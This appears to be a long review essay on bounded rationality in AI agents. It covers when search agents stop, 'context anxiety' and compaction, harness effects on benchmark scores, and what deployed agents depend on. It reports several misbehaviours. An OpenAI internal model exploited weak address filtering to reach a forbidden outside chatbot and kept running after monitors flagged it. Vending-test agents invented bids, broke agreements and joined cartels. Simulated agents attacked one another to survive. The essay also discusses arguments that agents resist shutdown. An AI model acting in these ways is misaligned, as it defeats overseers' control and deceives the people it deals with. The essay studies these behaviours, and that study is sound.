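Their time-matched contrast is the probability of answering in (a) minus the probability of answering in (b). If an agent answers 60% of the time in (a) and 20% in (b), the contrast is +0.40. If only elapsed time determines when the agent answers, the contrast is zero. A negative contrast can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful may be ready to answer. To allow for this, the researchers separately estimated the effect of each further useless result. For the three smallest models, each one lowered the probability of answering by one or two percentage points.

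They then gave the agents more information. Each cell below gives the share of correct answers, averaged over six patterns of failure, followed by the contrast.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 19% / −0.11 | 26% / −0.02 | 45% / −0.06 | 51% / −0.07 |
| Told the budget | 33% / −0.18 | 31% / −0.10 | 46% / −0.20 | 58% / 0.00 |
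| Told to answer after five useless results | 21% / −0.31 | 27% / +0.09 | 44% / −0.18 | 53% / +0.08 |
| Told the budget and a price per search | 33% / −0.18 | 32% / −0.17 | 46% / −0.19 | 58% / +0.09 |
| Made to answer after five useless results | 24% / +0.33 | 33% / +0.37 | 47% / +0.33 | 57% / +0.33 |

The agents did about as well when told their budget as when forced to stop, and Qwen2.5-7B did better when told. The three smaller models mostly waited until their last action and then answered. This is sensible if searches carry no penalty, because another search might help. Zhang and colleagues accept that waiting until a known deadline to answer loses nothing in this case.

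When the budget grew from eight actions to 16, the smaller models waited until the sixteenth to answer. They made about twice as many searches on a broken tool and got no more answers right. Agents under the enforced rule answered at the same point as before. In the condition that penalized searches, a correct answer scored 1 point and each search deducted 0.05. At that rate, waiting until the sixteenth action instead of stopping after five searches would lower the score by another 0.50 points.

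Stating the price didn't make the smaller models stop sooner. Claude Haiku 4.5 did respond to it, by answering almost every question regardless of the evidence, and it got about as many right as under the enforced rule. An operator who cares about the final score might be satisfied with that, even though the agent isn't stopping for the right reason.

Under the enforced rule, the harness counts useless results and, after five in a row, removes every option except answering. The rule itself therefore produces the positive contrast in the last row. The rule also raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. Timing mattered too, since the rule did better than a version that received "useless" signals at random steps. Judging results by a simple check for words shared with the question worked about as well as using the agent's own judgement.

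Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without extra instructions, tended to stop more often after a longer run of failures at the same step (a contrast of +0.12, based on when the tool actually failed). But it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have made it answer. The rule raised its success with a permanently broken tool from 40% to 51%. Across all six patterns, the gain was only 2.2 points, which could be chance in a sample of 100 questions.

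Reasoning didn't solve the problem either. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B gave up on the tool sooner but was no better at distinguishing a broken tool from one that would recover. When the tool was broken, it answered from memory on 97% of questions, compared with 11% with reasoning off. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions.

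The results held on 300 new questions and on a second task, checking factual claims. When the broken tool returned paragraphs on the right topic, the agents were less sure that the paragraphs were useless, and answered after five such judgements on 2% to 23% of questions. The experiment didn't test other ways that real tools fail, such as returning out-of-date pages.

### Why models do well on one task and badly on another

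The switch puzzles are the easiest of these tests in one important respect, because the prompt gives the number of variables and the model only has to match a familiar kind of problem with a familiar method. To divide a budget among six problems, as in the contests, a model must predict how its chance of solving each one will rise with more effort. Boddy and Dean's robot courier had this information, called a performance profile, for each of its algorithms, but the models in the contests did not.

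The search agents failed for a different reason. They already had the information they needed and judged it correctly, but their judgements hardly affected what they did next. More accurate predictions wouldn't help an agent like this unless the predictions also affected its actions.

Training may explain both failures. Developers often reward a model for solving a single problem, where it loses nothing by continuing. Search-R1, an agent trained with such rewards to use a search tool, kept searching until its budget ran out on 45% of questions when the tool was broken. Researchers could test this explanation by training two copies of one model, reducing only one copy's reward for each token and search it uses, and then giving each copy a set of new problems with one budget for the whole set. If the explanation is right, the copy trained with the reduced reward should divide its budget better.

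In the meantime, designers can build some of these decisions into the harness. Russell and Subramanian's standard applies to the whole program, so an agent stopped by its harness can be as good as one that stops by itself. But the designer has to choose the rule. Zhang and colleagues made agents give up on a tool after five failures, a limit they chose for tools that recovered after three at most. When they tested a tool that recovered after exactly five, agents gave up just before it began to work, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell by 21 percentage points.

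## Tests and field reports: running short of memory

The search agents in the previous section kept going when they had good reason to stop. Programming agents sometimes make the opposite mistake and stop early, as if their context window were nearly full when it isn't. Developers noticed this in 2025, and researchers have since tried to measure it.

### What developers saw

In September 2025 the software company Cognition rebuilt its programming agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Engineers call this behaviour "context anxiety", a term that implies nothing about whether the model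 has feelings.

Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't fix the problem, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Cognition also switched on a version of the model with a context window of a million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally.

A field report like this can show that something happens in real work. Cognition gives no counts, so we can't tell how often it happens, and we also can't tell how much Devin's own prompts contributed. Cognition was promoting a new product, though that gave it little reason to invent a fault in the model. The million-token fix is the most informative part, because a larger window that the model wasn't allowed to fill would have made no difference if long texts alone had spoiled its work.

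Anthropic, the model's maker, saw the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. It says compaction wasn't enough, because an agent that continues from a summary may still act as if it were running out of room. Its engineers instead cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a written handover, which made each run slower and more complicated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the engineers used the same harness with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were "dead weight".

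### Looking for worry in the reasoning

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi with 2 to 12 disks. They had another language model read the reasoning each model wrote before its answer and look for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. They counted a failure as anxiety if the model made such a remark and gave up, and as a lack of capability if it tried and got the moves wrong.

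By this measure, anxiety explained 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Cognition's complaint was about Sonnet 4.5, so the two reports may describe different behaviours. The puzzle test measures worry about the length of one answer, whereas Cognition saw a model misjudge how much room it had left in a long working session.

The detector makes many mistakes. Three people labelled 50 of the traces, though they agreed only moderately with one another. Compared with their consensus, the detector wrongly flagged 21% of the traces without worry and missed 20% of those with it. Low rates such as Sonnet 4.5's 11% could therefore consist largely of false alarms.

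Igbinedion and colleagues found that answers with signs of worry were right 15.3 percentage points less often, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers with signs of worry were also 54% longer.

They repeated the test with a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid with blocked cells. Answers that expressed worry were again less accurate, but this time they were shorter. *Lost in Context* describes the two sets of results as similar, although the effects on length were opposite. Worry about length was certainly misplaced here, since even the largest grid needs only about 24 short lines of moves.

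### Does the worry cause the errors?

Hard puzzles could produce both the remarks about length and the errors. The Tower of Hanoi is good for checking this because puzzles with the same number of disks are almost identical. However, the adjustment wrongly assumes that extra disks lower every model's accuracy by the same amount. Between five and eight disks, accuracy fell from 93% to 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 99% to 61% for o4-mini. A model may also make a mistake first and remark on the length afterwards.

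Some of the worry was justified. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move. The 4,095 moves for twelve disks therefore come to roughly 102,000 tokens, but the Claude models had a limit of 64,000. A Claude model that called the answer too long was right. (The paper also credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with solving 2% of these puzzles, which would be impossible if the estimate of 25 tokens were correct.)

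Igbinedion and colleagues attribute giving up on puzzles to poor estimates of length. Models that showed worry overestimated the tokens in their answers by 24%, while the others underestimated them by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after answering, and their estimates beforehand may have been different. An error of 24% is also too small to explain giving up on most puzzles. With ten disks, DeepSeek-R1 needs about 13,300 tokens, so overestimating by 24% gives about 16,500, far below its limit of 60,000.

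The proposed remedy gives better evidence about cause, because it changes the amount of worry. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that led to correct answers and showed no worry. They trained a second copy on all the correct reasoning, worried or not. The table shows how many of 30 puzzles each version solved.

| Test | Original model | Trained on worry-free reasoning | Trained on all correct reasoning |
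|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Path, 5 × 5 grid | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Path, 7 × 7 grid | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With seven disks, the worry-free training cut the detected rate of worry from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only one more puzzle, so worry can't have been the main obstacle there. On the small grids, the model solved eight more, but the copy trained on all correct reasoning solved six more, so removing the worried examples accounts for little of the gain. The five-disk result is the strongest evidence for removing them, but even there most of the difference comes from the copy trained on all correct reasoning getting worse.

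### When to compact

It is easier to measure when an agent compacts its history than to measure worry. In the NVIDIA report *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a command for compacting any part of their history. An archive kept the originals so the models could retrieve them. The models researched 90 questions about US government finances and entered 22 machine-learning competitions, with context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. A display showed them how much of the budget they had used.

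The standard instructions told the models to consider compacting only once they had used 85% of the budget. When the researchers removed that sentence, Kimi K3's median first compaction fell from about 84% of a 128,000-token budget to 29%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token budget. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it, its median first compaction came at 16% of a 128,000-token budget, or about 20,000 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

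Compacting early saves tokens because the harness resends a shorter text with each call. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens and every summary brings the text back down to 10,000. An agent that compacts at 29% of a 128,000-token budget then reads about 24,000 tokens per call on average, compared with 59,000 for one that waits until 84%. But the first agent compacts every 27 steps and the second every 97, so the first has more than three times as many chances to lose a detail.

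The savings were measured at a small token budget and the losses at larger ones. At 32,000 tokens, Kimi read 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context than when the harness did, and scored slightly higher (43% against 41%). At 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower when they managed their own context without the instruction to wait than when the harness managed it. That is about seven of the 90 questions, so chance may explain part of the gap. The results probably differ by budget because an agent with little room has to compact anyway, while one with plenty of room may discard details unnecessarily. However, Opus compacted earliest and showed no comparable loss.

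The details at risk include the user's rules. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which side constraints survived compaction only about 17% of the time. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries could lose or invent information in simple memory tests with a 32,000-token limit.

Devoto and colleagues also call early compaction "context anxiety". But their models had access to how much room they had, so a false belief about the limit is a poor explanation. Kimi's developer penalised the model during training for exceeding a token budget, which may have taught it to keep its text short in general. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that reasoning often starts to suffer well before the window is full, so compacting early can also be sensible.

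The timing can also change for a given model. Busch and colleagues gave seven models a paragraph recommending that they compact after finishing a substantial piece of work, and showed them no budget. Opus 5.5 compacted three or four times per session. It completed about as many tasks as it did in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and cost 34% less than it did in Claude Code with the window set to 200,000 tokens. Two of the other models never compacted.

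### One model, two memories

The harness can matter more than anything the model decides. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules without instructions. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

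The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, breaks the scores down by reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
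| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points more under OpenAI's arrangement than in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points more under OpenAI's arrangement than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Extra thinking seems to have largely recovered what the standard harness had discarded, which is the repeated work that the proofs about bounded memory predict. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was kept.

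OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, and the combined gain doesn't show how much each change contributed. ARC Prize's results for Astra are more independent evidence that the memory arrangement matters.

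Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The standard harness score shows how a model compares with others under the same simple conditions, while the other score shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. Many news reports mixed up the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

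### Real limits and mistaken beliefs

Astra had lost its earlier reasoning in the standard harness, whereas Cognition's agent still had room but acted as if it didn't. To separate the effect of a limit from the effect of believing there is one, an experimenter has to change either the limit or the agent's belief about it while keeping the other fixed.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBudget*, tested a real memory limit by running the same Qwen3 model with context windows of 128,000 and 8,000 tokens. When the model had two questions to answer in one session, the smaller window lowered its score only from 0.95 to 0.89 out of 2. With 32 questions, the score fell from 1.41 to 0.37 out of 32. The model did badly on the long sessions even with the larger window, so a small memory was only one of its problems.

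*Budget Internalization* (2026) describes the opposite test, in which the prompt told a model that it had 4,000 tokens for reasoning while the true limit stayed at 64,000. The model largely ignored the false limit. On competition maths problems, its average answer shrank from 27,300 tokens to 23,400 and its accuracy stayed at 76.1%. A version trained with a stated budget of 16,000 tokens was less accurate when the prompt stated that budget. Its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.4%, though cutting answers off at 16,000 tokens may account for part of the loss.

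*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested agents on repairing short programs, with a placebo to control for the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt. Enforcing a token budget changed how many programs the agents repaired, but telling them about the budget had no effect beyond the placebo's. The agents were open models running on ordinary processors, so the result doesn't contradict Cognition's observation of a model that tracked its own context window.

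Accurate information helps an agent that can use it. Wu and colleagues found that showing a search agent how much room it had left made little difference if the agent had no way to compact. When they hid this information from an agent they had trained to compact, its scores dropped.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found that five leading models consistently overestimated their chances of finishing within budget and kept spending tokens on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Stopping earlier would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed attempts. Agents can also finish early for reasons other than worry about limits. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an agent with a budget of 5 million tokens concluded that its workload contained 49 items, when it contained millions, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

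A designer therefore needs to compare the agent's belief with the real limit before choosing a remedy.

| | Enough room left | Too little room left |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts as if it has enough** | Nothing to fix | Warn the agent, or have the harness compact or stop it |
| **Agent acts as if it has too little** | Correct the estimate, or train the model to rely on an accurate one | Provide a larger window, a searchable record or better summaries |

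Even the right kind of remedy may not work. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, regardless of its compaction budget. An accurate display didn't stop Kimi from compacting early, but a one-sentence instruction to wait did.

Cognition's fix replaced one wrong estimate of the available context with another. The model behaved as if it had a million tokens, but the harness allowed only 200,000. This is safe if the harness compacts the text in time. Otherwise, the agent may start a long task that it has no room to finish.

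## Deployed systems: what an agent needs to keep running

A programming agent with plenty of room in its context window still stops if the power fails, its operator runs out of credit, or the company that hosts the model suspends the account. Better reasoning can't restore power, but an agent that expects such limits can sometimes plan around them.

### What one action depends on

Suppose a user asks an agent to order printer paper. The harness sends the conversation over the internet to the company that runs the model. That company's software checks the account's quota and balance, then passes the text to a data centre, where specialised chips compute the reply. The reply is an instruction to place an order. The harness checks that the agent has permission to spend money, and only then contacts the shop.

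| The agent needs | If it fails or someone withdraws it | If it is scarce | How it can change the agent's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Agent stops | Requests wait in a queue | Provider switches to a smaller model or less reasoning |
| Power | Agent stops | Data centre runs fewer chips | As for chips |
| Network | Most actions stop | Each action takes longer | Agent uses stored pages instead of live ones |
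| Quota | Agent stops until the quota resets | Calls must be further apart | Agent saves calls for important work |
| Money | Agent stops | Little effect on speed | Agent buys fewer searches or uses a cheaper model |
| Permission | Forbidden actions stop, or the whole agent does | Agent waits for approval | Agent picks something it may do |

If a provider allows an account a million tokens an hour and each call uses 50,000, the agent can make 20 calls an hour. If it compacts its history so that each call uses 10,000, it can make 100. The rate limit therefore gives the agent a reason to discard details.

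Servers can also become unreachable while they are still working. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in northern Virginia disrupted many websites, including the AI search service Perplexity. Amazon traced the fault to two automated programs that interfered with each other while updating network addresses. They left the address record for one of Amazon's main databases empty, so other computers couldn't find the database. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for much longer.

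An outage needn't destroy an agent's progress. The model stores nothing between calls, so the harness can save the text and resend it when service returns. Interrupted actions are more dangerous. If the shop receives an order for paper but the network fails before the confirmation arrives, an agent that repeats the order will buy the paper twice. The harness can prevent this by numbering each order and checking whether the shop already has that number before resending it.

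### When a provider lowers the effort

Unlike an outage, a reduction in how much a model reasons may take users weeks to notice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case. In February 2026 Claude Code ran a new model, Opus 4.6, at high reasoning effort by default. Some users complained that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, because its tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users then complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

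Users could have raised the setting themselves. Anthropic added notices to tell them so, but most stayed on medium.

Boris Cherny (bcherny), of the Claude Code team, defended the decision on Hacker News. He called the medium setting a "sweet spot" for most users that balanced intelligence against waiting time and cost. One user replied that they hadn't noticed the change until the quality of the work "nosedived", and that fixing things took perhaps a day.

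They could both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that medium effort saves two minutes per task but raises the chance of a serious mistake from 2% to 4%. If a mistake takes half an hour to repair, the extra mistakes add an average of 0.6 minutes per task, so medium effort is better. If it takes eight hours, they add 9.6 minutes and high effort is better, so a single default can't suit both kinds of work.

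Another participant claimed Anthropic had secretly cut reasoning to about a tenth of its former depth. Cherny said the change that prompted this suspicion only hid the reasoning. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, because the provider controls both how much the model reasons and how much of it customers see.

Anthropic's account doesn't show how much damage the lower effort did, partly because two other changes overlapped with the complaints. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, to reduce the computation needed to resume them. It meant to do this once per session, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing earlier computation, which Anthropic believes used up customers' quotas faster.

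The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic removed it four days later, after one of the company's tests showed a 3% drop in quality. This is the account's only figure for lost quality, and it concerns the word limit, not the effort setting.

### When the operator withdraws permission

OpenAI deliberately stopped its own agents in September 2026 after an incident described in Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). On 20 September, an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited weak filtering in the system that looks up internet addresses and used this to question an outside chatbot, which its task didn't permit. It still couldn't identify the person.

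OpenAI could withdraw permission only as fast as it could enforce the decision. Its monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown that staff expected didn't happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours more.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), adds that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

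The pause ended on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how, before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and then fixed the flaws they found. Exame reports that internal use of the models resumed the same day, after an 11-day pause. Exame counts from the incident on 20 September, but the Associated Press dates the decision to halt development to 25 September.

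Training resumed with a different limit, the loss of live internet access. The models now train on stored copies of web pages, so they can run but have fewer actions to choose from. Exame notes that the new protections apply to research environments, which are separate from those customers use. The reports therefore don't show that customers' agents stopped.

Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's control over its agents, including a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented pauses in internal training as part of how the company now paces its work.

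### Agents that pay their own way

In most deployments, the operator pays the bills and the agent never sees them. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents that had to cover a running cost themselves. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It emailed suppliers, set prices, and directed a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

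Each model had five runs. One person, with no prior knowledge of the task, also did it for five hours.

| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
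| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

The fee put little pressure on the agents. An agent that bought nothing could have paid it for 250 days, and the longest run lasted 222. Claude 3.5 Haiku's runs lasted about 62 days on average. An agent that did nothing for that long would have had around $376, slightly more than Haiku had on average.

Most failures came from mistaken beliefs and neglect. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed that deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, so it couldn't stock the machine. It also mistook a rule about unpaid fees for one that would end the run after ten days without sales. It searched for a nonexistent support team and announced that the business was closing. After finding that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Other agents, including o3-mini, spent long periods only waiting for the next day.

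The agents could read only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when that memory filled up.

A second version of the test lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the score as the agent's final money balance, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, the agent also has to pay $100 for every million tokens it writes. Writing 2,000 tokens about the price of crisps would therefore cost it 20 cents, and the value-of-computation problem is whether the extra thought would earn back more than that.

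The same summary gives 60 to 100 million output tokens per run, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000, far more than the daily fee. The count works out to at least 10,000 tokens per message, so it may include text the models read as well as text they wrote.

Scores have risen a lot. The summary lists $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $6,144 for GPT-5.4. The highest figure, from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, is an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic describes that test as a competition between models, so the three figures may not be directly comparable. It is also hard to tell from a final balance why an agent did well, so *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test, tracks performance at individual sites and over time.

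Real shops have been harder, partly because real customers bargain and play tricks. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco, an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other errors. Anthropic described a customer who offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Another agent, in a newspaper's offices, started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

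### Simulated hunger

A few researchers have made an agent's survival depend on what it gathers. In 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed language-model agents on a simulated grid, where they used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather more energy, share it, reproduce, or attack one another for it. When energy was plentiful, they often shared and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison, and the share that complied fell from 100% to 33%.

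These agents were playing a role. When one of them died, the program stopped prompting the model for that character's next move, but the model remained available to everyone else. The model had also learned from much human writing in which starving characters fight and frightened ones turn back. Avoiding the poison could also serve the task, since a dead agent can't bring back treasure.

Such a test can show how a model behaves when its prompt describes a need, but not that the model needs anything. The result is still useful because an operator could easily give a deployed agent a balance and tell it that zero means the end. To test how much the wording matters, researchers could run the same simulation with "points" in place of energy and "the episode ends" in place of death. If the attacks continued at the same rate, the incentives would explain them better than the language of survival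 does.

### Why an agent might seek resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent can have reason to protect itself and gather resources without any instinct for survival. His argument needs four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses actions by how much they are likely to advance it.
2. The agent can do more for its goal if it keeps running and has more money, energy and computing power.
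3. The agent understands this and has some means of acting on it.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.

Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess. Suppose it expects to win 100 more games if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. Blocking the switch would take effort worth five games and would work half the time. On average it gains 50 games and gives up five, so it should try. The robot would resist because it can't win games while it is off, not because it values existence for its own sake.

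Many goals don't satisfy the second premise. A robot whose goal concerns only tonight's game gains nothing by running tomorrow. A robot whose goal is ten wins, with no value placed on any more, is like Simon's house seller, who has an acceptable price in mind. It has less use for extra resources, though it might still gather some to make sure of the ten.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the argument mathematically, proving that in many simple decision problems, the best policy for most possible goals keeps options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But "most" here is measured over all possible goals, and training may produce only a small and unusual selection. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which no real agent follows perfectly.

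An agent that is unsure what its user wants may have reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose a planned action is equally likely to be worth 10 to the user or to do harm worth 20. Acting without asking is worth −5 on average. If the agent lets the user decide, and the user stops the action only when it would be harmful, the average is +5. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this situation in 2017. The benefit depends on the user being a good judge, and it disappears if the agent is already certain what the user wants.

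The vending tests provide some indirect evidence on the argument. The agents had been told to make money, so their pursuit of it doesn't show that they would seek money for other ends. Their methods are more informative. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deception and power-seeking by three earlier models. Andon Labs found neither in Opus 4.8, which still joined price cartels, though less often, and earned less.

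That result suggests the fourth premise can fail in practice. Opus 4.8 had the same instruction to make money, but something in its training apparently outweighed the gain from cheating. The first premise is doubtful for weaker models, since an agent that leaves its machine empty for weeks isn't choosing actions by their effect on its balance. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, although results vary with the model and the instructions.

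### Hunger, sleep and the off switch

People also depend on supplies they don't fully control, but their bodies warn them. Hunger grows before starvation begins, and someone who misses a night's sleep makes more mistakes but usually feels tired too. A language-model agent gets no such warning when its account is nearly empty. It finds out only if the harness reports the low balance or a call fails.

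An agent, unlike a person, can stop for 11 days and then carry on from the same thought, if the operator has saved the model, the text and the files it was working on. The operator can also start a hundred copies from that point, all with the same history. But if a provider has withdrawn the model in the meantime, the operator has to give the saved text to a different model, which may make different choices.

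Conditions keep changing while an agent is paused. A vending machine still incurs its $2 daily fee, its stock still passes its sell-by date, and a supplier's offer may expire. The agent's memory is intact when it resumes, but its plan may no longer work. A tired person can usually choose to sleep and finish the work in the morning, but a paused agent can't choose when to resume because someone else has to start it.

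## Arguments: do machines escape the limits on human reasoning?

Machines can already pause and resume in ways that people can't, and some researchers expect them to come close to perfect rationality. Others argue that every finite machine stays limited, or that its limits differ from human ones.

### The perfect economic agent

Economists have long built theories around *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who always maximises expected utility. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe AI research as an attempt to build an artificial version of this person, which they call *machina economicus*. They ask what would follow if the attempt succeeded, or came close enough for theories of rational choice to be useful.

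Parkes and Wellman suggest that economists' theories about designing market rules may suit artificial agents better than people. In some auctions, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. If a painting is worth €100 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is €105, a bidder who offers €110 wins the painting but pays €105 for it and loses €5. People in experiments often bid too much anyway, whereas a program can follow the best policy every time.

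Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where Parkes works, made a stronger claim in its news item about the paper. It said that people may not always decide rationally, but "well-conceived algorithms do".

The auction is easy because it has only one item. If an auctioneer sells 30 plots of land at once, and a plot is worth more to a buyer who also gets its neighbour, there are over a billion possible combinations of plots. Suitable rules can still make honest bidding the best strategy, but to bid honestly an agent has to work out what the combinations are worth to it. Programs can also have inconsistent preferences, as the language models' human-like choices between gambles showed.

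Machines do have a clear advantage in hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at about two billion cycles a second. Kaj Sotala adds that a digital mind can move to more powerful hardware, while people can't drastically upgrade their brains.

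The ratio of ten million overstates the difference in speed, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once and a processor does little in one cycle. If a machine did reason ten million times faster than a person, it could search a list ten million times as long in the same time. But each extra belief doubles the work of checking beliefs for contradictions by brute force. Ten million is about 2²³, so the machine could check only 33 beliefs in the time a person takes to check 10.

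### Agents that repair themselves

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a cent for each swap and end up with the original item, three cents poorer. An agent that noticed this and could rewrite its own program would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems of any design will tend to clarify their goals, express them as a utility function and act more like the rational agents of economics, unless something counteracts this tendency. If he is right, the biases of today's models may be temporary.

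Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself, if it foresees the effects and judges them by its current goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak asked whether the same holds for an agent whose choices are slightly worse than optimal.

In their model, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and can replace its own policy at any time. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, each step counts 10% less than the one before, and the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The agent's choices at the start bring an expected total at most ε below the best possible. By step t, its changes to itself may have reduced the value of its future from then on by as much as about

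min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

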